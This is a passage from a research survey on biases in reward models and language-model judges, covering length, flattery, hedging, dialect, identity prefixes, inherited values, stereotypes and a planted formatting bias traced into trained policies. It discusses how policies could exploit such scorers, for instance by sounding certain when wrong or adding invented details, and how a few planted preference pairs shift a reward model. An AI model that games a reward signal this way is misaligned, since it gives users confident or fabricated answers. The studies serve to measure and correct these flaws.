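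### Skew and miscalibration

Even a well-measured preference for a feature isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use two measures. *Skew* is how often the scorer prefers the version with the feature. *Miscalibration* is how often the scorer's choice differs from the choice of most human raters. For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the scorer prefers the version with the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. Over $n$ pairs,

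$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|.$$

The ideal skew is the human skew, which may be far from 50 percent. The ideal miscalibration is zero, and choosing by coin toss would give a miscalibration of about 50 percent. A scorer can match the human skew and still be poorly calibrated. If people prefer flattery in one half of the pairs and the scorer prefers it in the other half, both have a skew of 50 percent, but they disagree about every pair.

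The researchers used double rewriting to build pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The flattery questions stated an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, the researchers chose questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly worse. They tested four reward models trained on the same preference data and three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

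Skew alone can mislead because people may favor the same feature. The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people usually did too, so miscalibration was only about 15 percent. The skew for length was much smaller, at 60.1 percent, but the reward models disagreed with people more often on it. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

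The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on about 40 percent of pairs. The judges preferred the flattering version roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. A developer who replaces human annotators with judges to save money may therefore get preference data in which flattering answers are preferred more often than in human data.

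Averaged over all five features, the reward models disagreed with people 39.4 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes, since a majority vote among three people can easily go the other way when the choice is close. With 100 pairs per feature, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about ten points, so the results for jargon and vagueness may be no worse than chance.

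Vagueness is also hard to change without changing the content. In the researchers' example about exercise, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers diabetes risk, while the vague one says only that it "supports health". A scorer that prefers the vague answer may be rewarding vagueness, or it may be bad at recognising useful information.

### Tests with a known right answer

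Fein and colleagues used questions with correct answers, so they didn't need human votes. To test for length bias, they took school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and made three responses to each: a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong solution of similar length (184 words on average) and a wordy version of the correct solution (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. An unbiased model would do so equally often with the short and the wordy version.

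The table gives the results for five reward models, along with results from two of their other tests, which used several question sets.

| Reward model | Short correct solution beats wrong one | Wordy correct solution beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
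| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. It did well only when the correct solution was much longer. By contrast, the accuracy of the four newer models fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution was wordy. Their developers seem to have overcorrected when trying to reduce wordiness.

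Part of that fall may be legitimate. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, wrote the wordy versions. It was told to keep the same answer, but it may have made mistakes in the added explanation, which a good scorer should penalise.

In a correlational test on responses from the benchmark RewardBench 2, however, the same four models' scores rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer responses in that benchmark may be better, or the models may reward length in conversation and penalise it in maths. Anyone who looked only at the correlations would conclude that these models favour wordiness, and might respond by penalising length further.

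To test reactions to uncertainty, the researchers compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Using a fixed template prevents a rewriter from making unrequested changes. The researchers hold that a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged one, that both should score higher than a wrong answer, and that a wrong answer should score higher if it is hedged.

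Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Most of the models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated without hedging. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer less than 1 percent of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on one set of factual questions, where it preferred the hedged version 63 percent of the time. A policy trained to maximize such scores would benefit from sounding certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

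Two other tests changed the prompt and kept the response the same. The first added a line in which the user suggests an answer. The researchers kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so that favoring the user's answer couldn't be a reasonable way to handle a question the model would otherwise get wrong. All five models still often scored the user's wrong answer highest, as the last column of the table shows. AllenAI-Llama-8B gave the top score to 58 percent of wrong suggestions and nearly all correct ones. DeBERTa gave it to 63 percent of wrong suggestions and only 60 percent of correct ones, so a bias toward the user's answer can't fully explain its errors.

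In the second, they changed the order of the possible answers in the question. When the question gave the options in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on the maths questions differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. Order made no difference to the same model on BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, so a single figure for a model's "position bias" would hide the difference between tasks.

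Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the writing style of particular language models, using correlations instead of edited pairs. They took 4,800 responses from 24 models and measured how much more likely each response was under one language model than under a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and language model. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards or against certain styles, but the test can't separate style from quality, because some language models write better answers than others and there were no pairs with the same content in two models' styles.

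### Dialect and identity

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse response, and converted them from mainstream English into African American Language using fixed rules for grammar and spelling. Speakers of the dialect had helped validate these rules in earlier research.

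When both responses were in the dialect, the reward models picked the better one less often, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. A small drop can include serious mistakes. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly gave the higher score to the refusal. In the converted version, where the main change to the prompt was a missing "is", it gave the higher score to the response that provided the PIN.

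The researchers also compared the scores of the same response in the two varieties. On the converted text, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant preference.

The human-written pairs came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they are unlike the text that reward models normally score. Speakers rated the spelling rules used to convert the other text only 3 out of 5 for naturalness on average. Reber and colleagues found that typos lower scores, and a reward model may treat unusual spellings as typos. The evidence that these models judge quality less accurately in converted dialect text is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give lower scores to the dialect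 as people write it.

When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models also scored a reply in mainstream English above one in the dialect. Whether this is a bias depends on what speakers of the dialect want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English. Measuring skew requires a human baseline from the people concerned, and this experiment didn't have one.

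In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) made a much simpler edit, adding a sentence such as "I am a woman." before a response and leaving the rest unchanged. They trained their own reward models on public datasets, including posts from Reddit forums where people ask for advice and vote on the replies.

A model trained on the legal advice forum preferred a reply beginning "I am a woman." to the same reply without that sentence in 98.8 percent of cases. Much of this effect was unrelated to gender, since the model also preferred "I am a man." to no prefix 93 percent of the time. Comparing the two prefixes directly is more informative, and the model preferred "I am a woman." in 90 percent of those comparisons.

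A win rate is a poor measure of the size of a bonus, because a reply with even a tiny bonus will win every time if the replies are otherwise identical. The researchers therefore also added prefixes to pairs in which one reply was better than the other. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse reply cut the model's accuracy from 79 to 61 percent, and adding "I am black." cut it by 15 points. The bonus was evidently large enough to outweigh many real differences in quality.

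The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit data usually preferred the prefix "I am black." to "I am white." and preferred any prefix to none. Models trained on Anthropic's data, where chatbots wrote the responses, tended to prefer "I am white." to "I am black." and generally scored responses highest with either no prefix or "I am white." The underlying language models' preferences varied before this training but became similar after training on the same data. This suggests that the bias came mainly from the preference data, whereas Christian, Thompson and colleagues traced differences in values to the base models.

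Chatbots don't normally begin legal advice by stating their gender, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such a bias affects real outputs. Kumar and colleagues present the prefixes as a diagnostic tool and show that irrelevant words can strongly affect a reward model that looks accurate on ordinary test data.

### Separating bias from ignorance

A scorer that prefers a wrong answer may be biased, or it may just be unable to tell which answer is right. If a judge accepts a calm, plainly worded claim that the square root of 36 is 7, we don't need a surface feature to explain the mistake. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call this a *judgement error* and argue that earlier benchmarks counted many such errors as biases.

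The benchmark JudgeBiasBench covers twelve types of bias. Seven concern the surface of a response: length, citations, formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and specific-looking details. Two concern the surrounding text, such as a claim that 90 percent of people prefer one of the responses. The other three concern the order of the responses, cues about gender and cues about race.

The researchers begin with 500 human-labelled pairs for each type of bias and add the relevant feature. In one of their illustrations, the correct response says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the wrong one says the opposite but cites an invented reference work. They count a bias only when the judge had chosen correctly before the edit. A judge that doesn't understand decimals would get the original pair wrong, so its mistake wouldn't count. (Some correct choices will be lucky guesses that almost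 any edit could overturn, so weak judges may still look more biased than they are.)

An edit can also change which response is really better. Adding details to the worse response, for example, might make it the better one. The researchers therefore use a strong language model to check each edited pair and discard any pair where the check reverses the original preference.

The checking model in this *consistency filter* may have the same biases as the judges under test. If an invented citation misleads the checker, the filter removes that pair from the benchmark, even though the citation might also have misled the judges. The benchmark may therefore underestimate the biases that language models share.

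Zhou and colleagues tested eleven judges that write out their verdicts and seven models that output scores, and found substantial biases of both kinds, with large differences between models. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) later ran the benchmark on three public reward models in *RewardExplainer*, a paper mainly about finding biases that aren't on any list. The three models scored 63, 69 and 76, where a higher score means less bias.

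### Searching for unknown biases

Every test described so far checks a feature that someone thought of, so a reward model could pass all of them and still reward a feature that no researcher would have guessed. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to suggest which features a reward model might be biased toward.

Their method starts by having several language models respond to prompts on one topic. Another model reads these responses with their reward scores and suggests features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. A rewriter then produces versions of the responses with and without each feature. The researchers count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but makes a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the response. The method keeps the most promising features, a language model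 suggests variations on them, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers confirmed the surviving features with rewriters from three companies to reduce the risk that one rewriter's habits would produce a false result. They ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, the leaderboard leader listed in the table above as Skywork-Llama-8B. Across 20 topics, they found 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts.

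The strangest candidate was a preference for three spaces between words. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one of the sampled responses led the language model to propose that spelling errors might raise the score. Spelling errors lowered the score, and so did repeated words, which the model tried next. Extra spaces between words raised it, and the next round narrowed this to triple spaces. In that round, triple spacing added 0.41 points to the average reward on questions about politics, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3 percent of the time. The preference also appeared on most topics that called for ordinary conversational text.

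Another candidate has clearer practical importance. In the search, quotations attributed to named officials appeared to raise the score on questions about events that never happened. The researchers then tested a broader feature that they had written themselves, the inclusion of specific, false details about the imaginary event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means annotators should prefer the invented version about 93 percent of the time, but the judge preferred it 16 percent of the time.

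Wang and colleagues also show that a bias can depend so much on the prompts that testing only a broad mixture of them misses it. Of seven formatting features, Skywork-V2-8B rewarded only bold text on such a mixture, but it also rewarded lists when users asked for how-to guides.

The researchers planted known biases in a reward model to test what the search might overlook. The first step often found a planted bias even when its effect was small compared with the noise in the scores. It did worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled responses had the feature, because it can suggest only features that vary among those responses. Later rounds may find rarer features, as they did with the triple spaces.

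The search also can't find a bias that the judge and the reward model share, because it counts a feature as a bias only if the judge prefers responses without it. Flattery could be one such shared bias, because the judges in the experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues strongly preferred it.

RewardExplainer, a method from He and colleagues, trains a language model, the *explainer*, to read two responses that a reward model has scored and suggest which behaviour earned the higher-scoring one its score. The researchers test each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. They then train the explainer to prefer passing suggestions to failing ones.

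Requiring success in both directions gives some protection against unrequested changes. If a rewriter improves every text it edits, the first edit will seem to work for almost any suggestion, but the second will tend to fail.

For one reward model, 48 percent of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 36 percent for GPT-4o. About half of the explanations failed even after training, though they may have sounded plausible. These explanations are useful as hypotheses, but each needs to be tested separately.

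From 50 pairs of responses scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six behaviours that might earn reward without improving the answer. These were padding, formal wording, repeating the user's own details, mentioning loosely related topics, sounding decisive and giving precise-looking estimates of uncertainty. Their example of the last is a response that adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to its forecast. Fein and colleagues had found that other reward models penalise "I'm not entirely sure". The findings may differ because the models differ, but "expressing uncertainty" may also be too broad a category, since reward models may penalise vague doubt while rewarding numerical estimates of it.

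Finding a bias in a reward model doesn't show that a policy will learn to exploit it. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the text their search produced is very unlike anything a policy would normally write. If a policy never puts three spaces between words, selection can't make that spacing more common. Invented details are a more likely problem, because language models already produce them.

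## Comparisons across reward models: inherited values and social preferences

A bias in one reward model may be specific to one training run. Scoring the same text with many reward models shows how common the bias is, and whether models that share a base model, a dataset or a developer also share it. Most of these comparisons can't show what causes a difference, because public reward models differ in many ways at once.

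### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model writes by choosing tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a question has a finite number of possible one-token answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. There were about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3. This *exhaustive token search* ranks every one-token answer, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which ones are worth testing.

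The researchers chose ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. One developer had trained two of the ten, one Gemma-based and one Llama-based, on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "love", and the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first. At the bottom of the ranking, the Gemma-based model had mostly slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model had mostly fragments of computer code.

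Christian and colleagues quantified this observation in their 2026 paper on inherited values. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. *Agency* words concern individual goals ("success", "skills", "freedom"), and *communion* words concern relationships ("love", "friends", "family"). When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium.

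On the questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. We would expect this if the scores reflect something like a value, whereas a model that simply favoured the word "love" would score it highly as an answer to either question. A second dictionary, covering five kinds of moral concern, gave less clear results. Llama-based models favoured words about authority, and Gemma-based models favoured words about loyalty and sanctity. But these differences were in the same direction for both questions, so they may reflect only a preference for the words themselves.

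The Gemma-based and Llama-based models also differ in emphasis, though both rank love and related words near the top. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

### The same split in the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they started from should show it too. Christian and colleagues checked how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each of 82 agency and communion nouns as the answer. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

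They also found a way to express the difference between two language models as a reward. Recall that training against a reward $r$ multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. This can be run backwards. Take any two models, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and ask what reward would have turned the first into the second. The answer is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

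where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and so drops out when we compare answers. This is the *implicit reward*. It exists whether or not anyone ever trained one model from the other.

The raw log ratio can be large for tokens that neither model is likely to produce. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10 percent of the time and Llama 40 percent, the log ratio is 1.39 with $\beta = 1$. A junk token that each model almost never produces, with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama, has a log ratio of 13.8, ten times as large. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.35 for "Freedom" and 0.000007 for the junk token.

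With this weighting, "Freedom" was the word that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B. At the other end of the ranking, "Love" was second only to a formatting symbol. Nothing in the method favours value words, so this is stronger evidence than the dictionary results. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, though the weighting could explain some of this growth if larger models concentrate more of their probability on a single answer.

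### Training on identical data

Other explanations remain possible because the ten public reward models also differ in size, training data and quality. In the 2025 experiment, leaderboard rank predicted which models produced similar rankings much better than base model did, and base model added little after controlling for leaderboard rank. But three of the Gemma-based models held ranks 2, 3 and 5, while all six Llama-based models fell between 10 and 20, so it is hard to separate the effects of base model and leaderboard rank in this sample.

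Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, keeping the preference data and every training setting identical for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, and another used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They repeated the token search after every 1,000 training steps.

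On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. It then stopped narrowing before it had closed, with more than half of the training left. The preference data brought the models closer by raising the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for "families" and "marriages".

More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, and the choice of dataset mattered little. Roughly 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to mitigate the difference, but that figure probably doesn't generalise. When the researchers added a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, its reward model leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's. Its gap did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it had not closed after 100,000 pairs of the other data. The runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added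 weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Full training might overwrite more of the values inherited from the base model.

Two public reward models still showed a large gap in values after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers had added a term to the training objective that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and this term may also have preserved the base model's values. The result is therefore weaker evidence that more data can't close the gap than it would be without that term.

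Only the starting model differed in the controlled runs, so the starting model caused the gap. The runs don't isolate which part of it is responsible, because Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, pretraining text and the instruction training that Meta and Google gave them. The split in the raw pretrained versions suggests that pretraining is responsible, but nobody has yet pretrained two otherwise identical models on different text to confirm it.

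Reward models trained on identical data can still differ in their values, because very few preference pairs show whether the annotator would rank love above freedom. When the data don't determine such a ranking, it plausibly comes from the base model's existing tendencies.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in chatbots in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained eight chatbots, one for each combination of two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. They then tested the chatbots on situations that call for tact, such as what to tell a friend whose cake deserves one star out of five, and used the replies to estimate how much weight each chatbot gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model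 seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. This ranking is tentative because the experiment compared only two of each.

One-word answers are an odd thing to measure, because users rarely ask what the greatest thing ever is. Christian and colleagues also did not train a chatbot against their reward models to test whether it would talk more about freedom.

### Biases that cancel out

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models for stereotypes, which are closer to what people usually mean by bias. Sixteen were ordinary reward models. The other eleven were language models trained directly on preference data, and these models can score outputs through their implicit reward.

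The main test uses 2,123 pairs of sentences from the StereoSet dataset. Both sentences in a pair continue the same context, such as "My professor is a Hispanic man". One fits a stereotype ("He came here illegally") and the other contradicts it ("He is a legal citizen"). An unbiased reward model would score the stereotyped sentence higher in about half the pairs.

A single total can hide biases that differ by topic. If a scorer prefers the stereotype in 70 of 100 pairs about gender and 30 of 100 pairs about race, it prefers the stereotype in 100 of 200 pairs overall, as chance would give. Adding 200 gender pairs with the same 70 percent preference raises the total to 240 of 400, or 60 percent. The scorer now looks biased, although only the test has changed. Measuring the distance from 50 percent separately for each topic gives 20 points for both topics in both tests.

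Something very similar happened with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an older relative of Skywork-V2-8B, in which Wang and colleagues found the bias toward triple spaces. The counts below follow from the log-odds that Ghazaryan and Dönmez report.

| Topic | Pairs | Prefers the anti-stereotype | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 88 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 349 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 558 | 57% |
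| Religion | 78 | 47 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 1,042 | 49% |

The total of 49 percent would pass almost any audit, but a user who asks about a nurse still gets the full gender bias. Selection works on one prompt at a time, so an opposite preference about race on another prompt does not offset it.

Of the 16 ordinary reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and 12 the occupational stereotype. None significantly preferred the reverse of either. On race, seven models leaned one way and seven the other.

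WinoGender, another gender test, gave different results. It uses sentences such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and changes only the pronoun. Six of the 16 reward models leaned towards "he", four towards "she" and six towards neither. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no leaning on this test, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes among the five models that the researchers studied most closely. The two results are compatible, because a scorer that preferred "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses would show no overall leaning on pronouns once the two preferences again cancelled out.

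### Leaderboard rank and stereotypes

A developer choosing a reward model will probably look at a leaderboard. Ghazaryan and Dönmez asked whether higher-ranked models are less biased, using the 24 of their models that had RewardBench scores. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and –1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.80) with accuracy on questions about safety and morality that have an agreed answer. They also correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) and religious ones (0.52). For gender stereotypes the correlation was –0.37, which would mean that higher-scoring models are more biased about gender, but a correlation of that size could fairly easily arise by chance with 24 models.

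The correlations for both race and gender depend on which models are in the sample. The language models trained directly on preferences cluster near zero on gender and tend to have low benchmark scores, while ordinary reward models score the stereotype higher whatever their rank. Mixing the two kinds produces the downward slope. Among the 13 ordinary reward models alone, the correlation is 0.18 for gender and rises to 0.73 for race.

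The race correlation has a different weakness. It disappeared (–0.06) when Ghazaryan and Dönmez subtracted each base-model family's average from its members' scores, so that Llama-based models, for example, were compared only with each other. Some families score well on the benchmark and also avoid racial stereotypes, but within a family the better-scoring models are no less biased. This fits the idea that reward models inherit social preferences from their base models, but it is only suggestive because families also differ in age, size and the preference data their developers used.

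Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, concluded, more reassuringly, that the best reward models are also the fairest. They had eight reward models score 2,000 expert-written abstracts from each of eight academic fields, on the assumption that a fair model would give every field the same average score, and none of the models did. They then divided the largest gap between any two fields' averages by the model's overall average score. This relative gap was smallest for the models ranked first and second on RewardBench, at 12 and 10 percent, and was 263 percent for the worst model.

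This measure depends on where zero falls on the score scale, which is arbitrary. If two fields average 1 and 3, the gap is 100 percent of the mean. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the model's preferences, but it reduces the gap to 17 percent. The same researchers also computed a statistic that adding a constant doesn't affect, which compares the differences between fields with the spread within them. On that statistic, the second-ranked model still did best of the eight, but the top-ranked model was second worst. The claim that better models are fairer therefore depends largely on the choice of measure.

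### Sensitivity to the prompt

Ghazaryan and Dönmez report that some of these tests are fragile. Their StereoSet prompts contain only the context sentence, with no instruction. When they added "Continue the following text with one more sentence", 13 to 23 percent of the individual choices between stereotype and anti-stereotype changed. The leanings on gender, profession and race that had been distinguishable from zero all kept their direction, so the wording does not explain the cancellation.

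Other findings held up less well. InternLM2-7B had preferred an irrelevant sentence to a coherent but stereotyped one 56 percent of the time, which looked like overcorrection against stereotypes. Selecting outputs with such a model would rank relevant answers lower. With the added instruction, the figure fell to about 13 percent, similar to the other models. On WinoGender, changing the wording changed up to 32 percent of choices. Rerunning identical inputs with a different batch size changed 2 to 20 percent, so small differences between models on that test are not meaningful.

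The largest reversal concerned moral common sense. The 70-billion-parameter model at the top of the benchmark ranking ranked the acceptable action above the unacceptable one in only 39 percent of properly matched pairs, which is worse than guessing. The prompt had asked whether an action was morally acceptable, but each reply only described an action, so neither reply in a pair answered the yes-or-no question. When the prompt asked for a description of an acceptable action, the same model scored 99.6 percent.

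### Whose opinions the scores match

Many questions have no correct answer, but researchers can still test whose answers a reward model favours. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven older reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle exponentiated the scores, rescaled them to add up to 1, and compared the resulting distribution of opinion with the real answers of 60 demographic groups.

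For questions with ordered answers, such as "very good" to "very bad", the comparison measures how many steps along the scale answers would have to move, on average, for a group's distribution to match the reward model's. Dividing that number by the longest possible move and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. If a group's answers to a four-option question split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the reward model gives each option 25 percent, the average move is half a step out of a possible three, so the score is 0.83.

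How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The models were more alike in which groups they matched best, and their rankings of the groups by match had an average correlation of 0.67. The best matches were with people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a group did not reliably bring it closer to that group's views.

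The worked example shows a problem with reading these figures as opinions. A reward model that gave all four options the same score would still match the group at 0.83, even though its scores favor no option. A model whose scores span a narrow range produces nearly even distributions, so part of the variation between models may come from the scale of their scores. Narrow ranges could also explain the consistent ordering of groups, because models with nearly even distributions will all best match the groups whose answers are most evenly spread.

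Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had public reward models score matched left-leaning and right-leaning statements. All of the models favoured the left-leaning ones, and some came from the same developers as the models in Elle's paper. The two papers' findings don't strictly conflict, since region and education are not the same as party, but read alone, each would give a very different impression of which groups' views these models favour.

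Christian, Kirk and colleagues compared their ten reward models' rankings with those from a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The starkest difference was for "Black people", which visitors ranked about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items and the models ranked 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that training data meant to make models harmless mentions identity groups mainly in rejected responses, so reward models learn to penalize the mention itself. The site's visitors are not a representative sample. Some of the low score may also be legitimate, because the name of any ethnic group is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

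### Which preferences count as bias

The definition of scorer bias is hard to apply to love and freedom, because neither is the better answer. The result of Christian and colleagues is troubling because two reward models that supposedly represent the same annotator choices differ because of their base models. We can object to that without taking a side on the values.

Stereotype tests involve a value judgement. Ghazaryan and Dönmez treat the anti-stereotypical sentence as the preferred one, and acknowledge that judgements about bias and fairness vary between populations. One could reasonably want a scorer to be indifferent between the two sentences. By that standard, a model that prefers the anti-stereotypical sentence 60 percent of the time is as far off as one that prefers it 40 percent of the time.

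Formal definitions of fairness also conflict. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) sets out several for reward models. *Demographic parity* requires the model's predicted preferences to be the same, on average, for every group. Another definition requires equal error rates across groups. Suppose older users really do prefer the more formal of two answers 70 percent of the time, and younger users 40 percent. A reward model that predicted every choice correctly would have equal error rates (zero for both groups) but violate demographic parity. A third definition, *counterfactual fairness*, allows differences between groups that permitted attributes explain, but people can still disagree about which attributes to permit.

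A reward model's uneven ability across languages can also look like a difference in values. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested reward models on questions about ten cultures, each in its own language. One Gemma-based model scored 78 for German and 68 for Arabic. The gap may come from a preference for German norms or just from a weaker grasp of Arabic.

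The dispute is sharpest over politics. Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models only on datasets about factual truth, after removing explicitly political content, and 11 of 12 still scored left-leaning statements higher. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that aligned models are bound to lean left. If so, developers could not remove the lean without giving up some of their alignment goals. Others regard the lean as an ordinary bias that developers should correct. The truthfulness experiment doesn't settle which view is right, because the lean could have come from the facts in the datasets, a remaining pattern in the wording of true and false statements, or the base models.

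## Selection experiments: following a bias into the chosen outputs and the trained model

The tests described so far measure the scorer alone. How much of its bias reaches the outputs also depends on what the generator writes and how strong the selection is, so researchers have also measured the outputs. Some plant a known bias and follow it through best-of-N selection or training, while others take a scorer as it is and check the answers it accepts.

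### Bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, added a preference for formatting to preference data and traced it through to a trained policy. They first removed every pair from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in which a response contained the format they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which the responses differed only in that the preferred one had either bold text or a list. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 edited pairs for each format.

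Without planted pairs, the reward model preferred the bold version 57.5 percent of the time and the list version 51 percent of the time. When planted pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data (about 500 pairs at most), these figures rose to 88 and 77.5 percent. For lists, planted pairs making up just 0.14 percent of the data raised the figure to 71.5 percent. The planted pairs probably had such a large effect because the researchers had removed all other examples of the format, so nothing in the data contradicted them. In an ordinary dataset, lists appear in both preferred and rejected responses, so it might take more pairs to shift the reward model as far.

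For best-of-N, the researchers drew candidates from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and selected with a reward model that preferred bold text in 83 percent of edited pairs and lists in 80 percent. As N grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. The odds of each rose by a factor of about 1.4, which is modest for such strong preferences. Even a tiny bonus can decide an edited pair, but best-of-N candidates differ in many other ways.

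Both formats also became more common under the reward model with no planted pairs, although lists barely affected its scores in edited pairs. The covariance rule suggests this may be because answers with lists also tend to be more thorough. Researchers reported in 2026 that a bias correlated with quality can grow even under scorers that do not reward it.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies, starting from a version of Llama-3-8B that hardly ever used bold text. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The reward model formed each pair by picking the best and worst of five answers to a prompt. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. In iterative DPO, the partly trained policy wrote new answers in each of three rounds. They also used PPO, a reinforcement learning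 algorithm that scores new answers throughout training.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO, planted bias | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO, planted bias | 26.9% | 55.6% |
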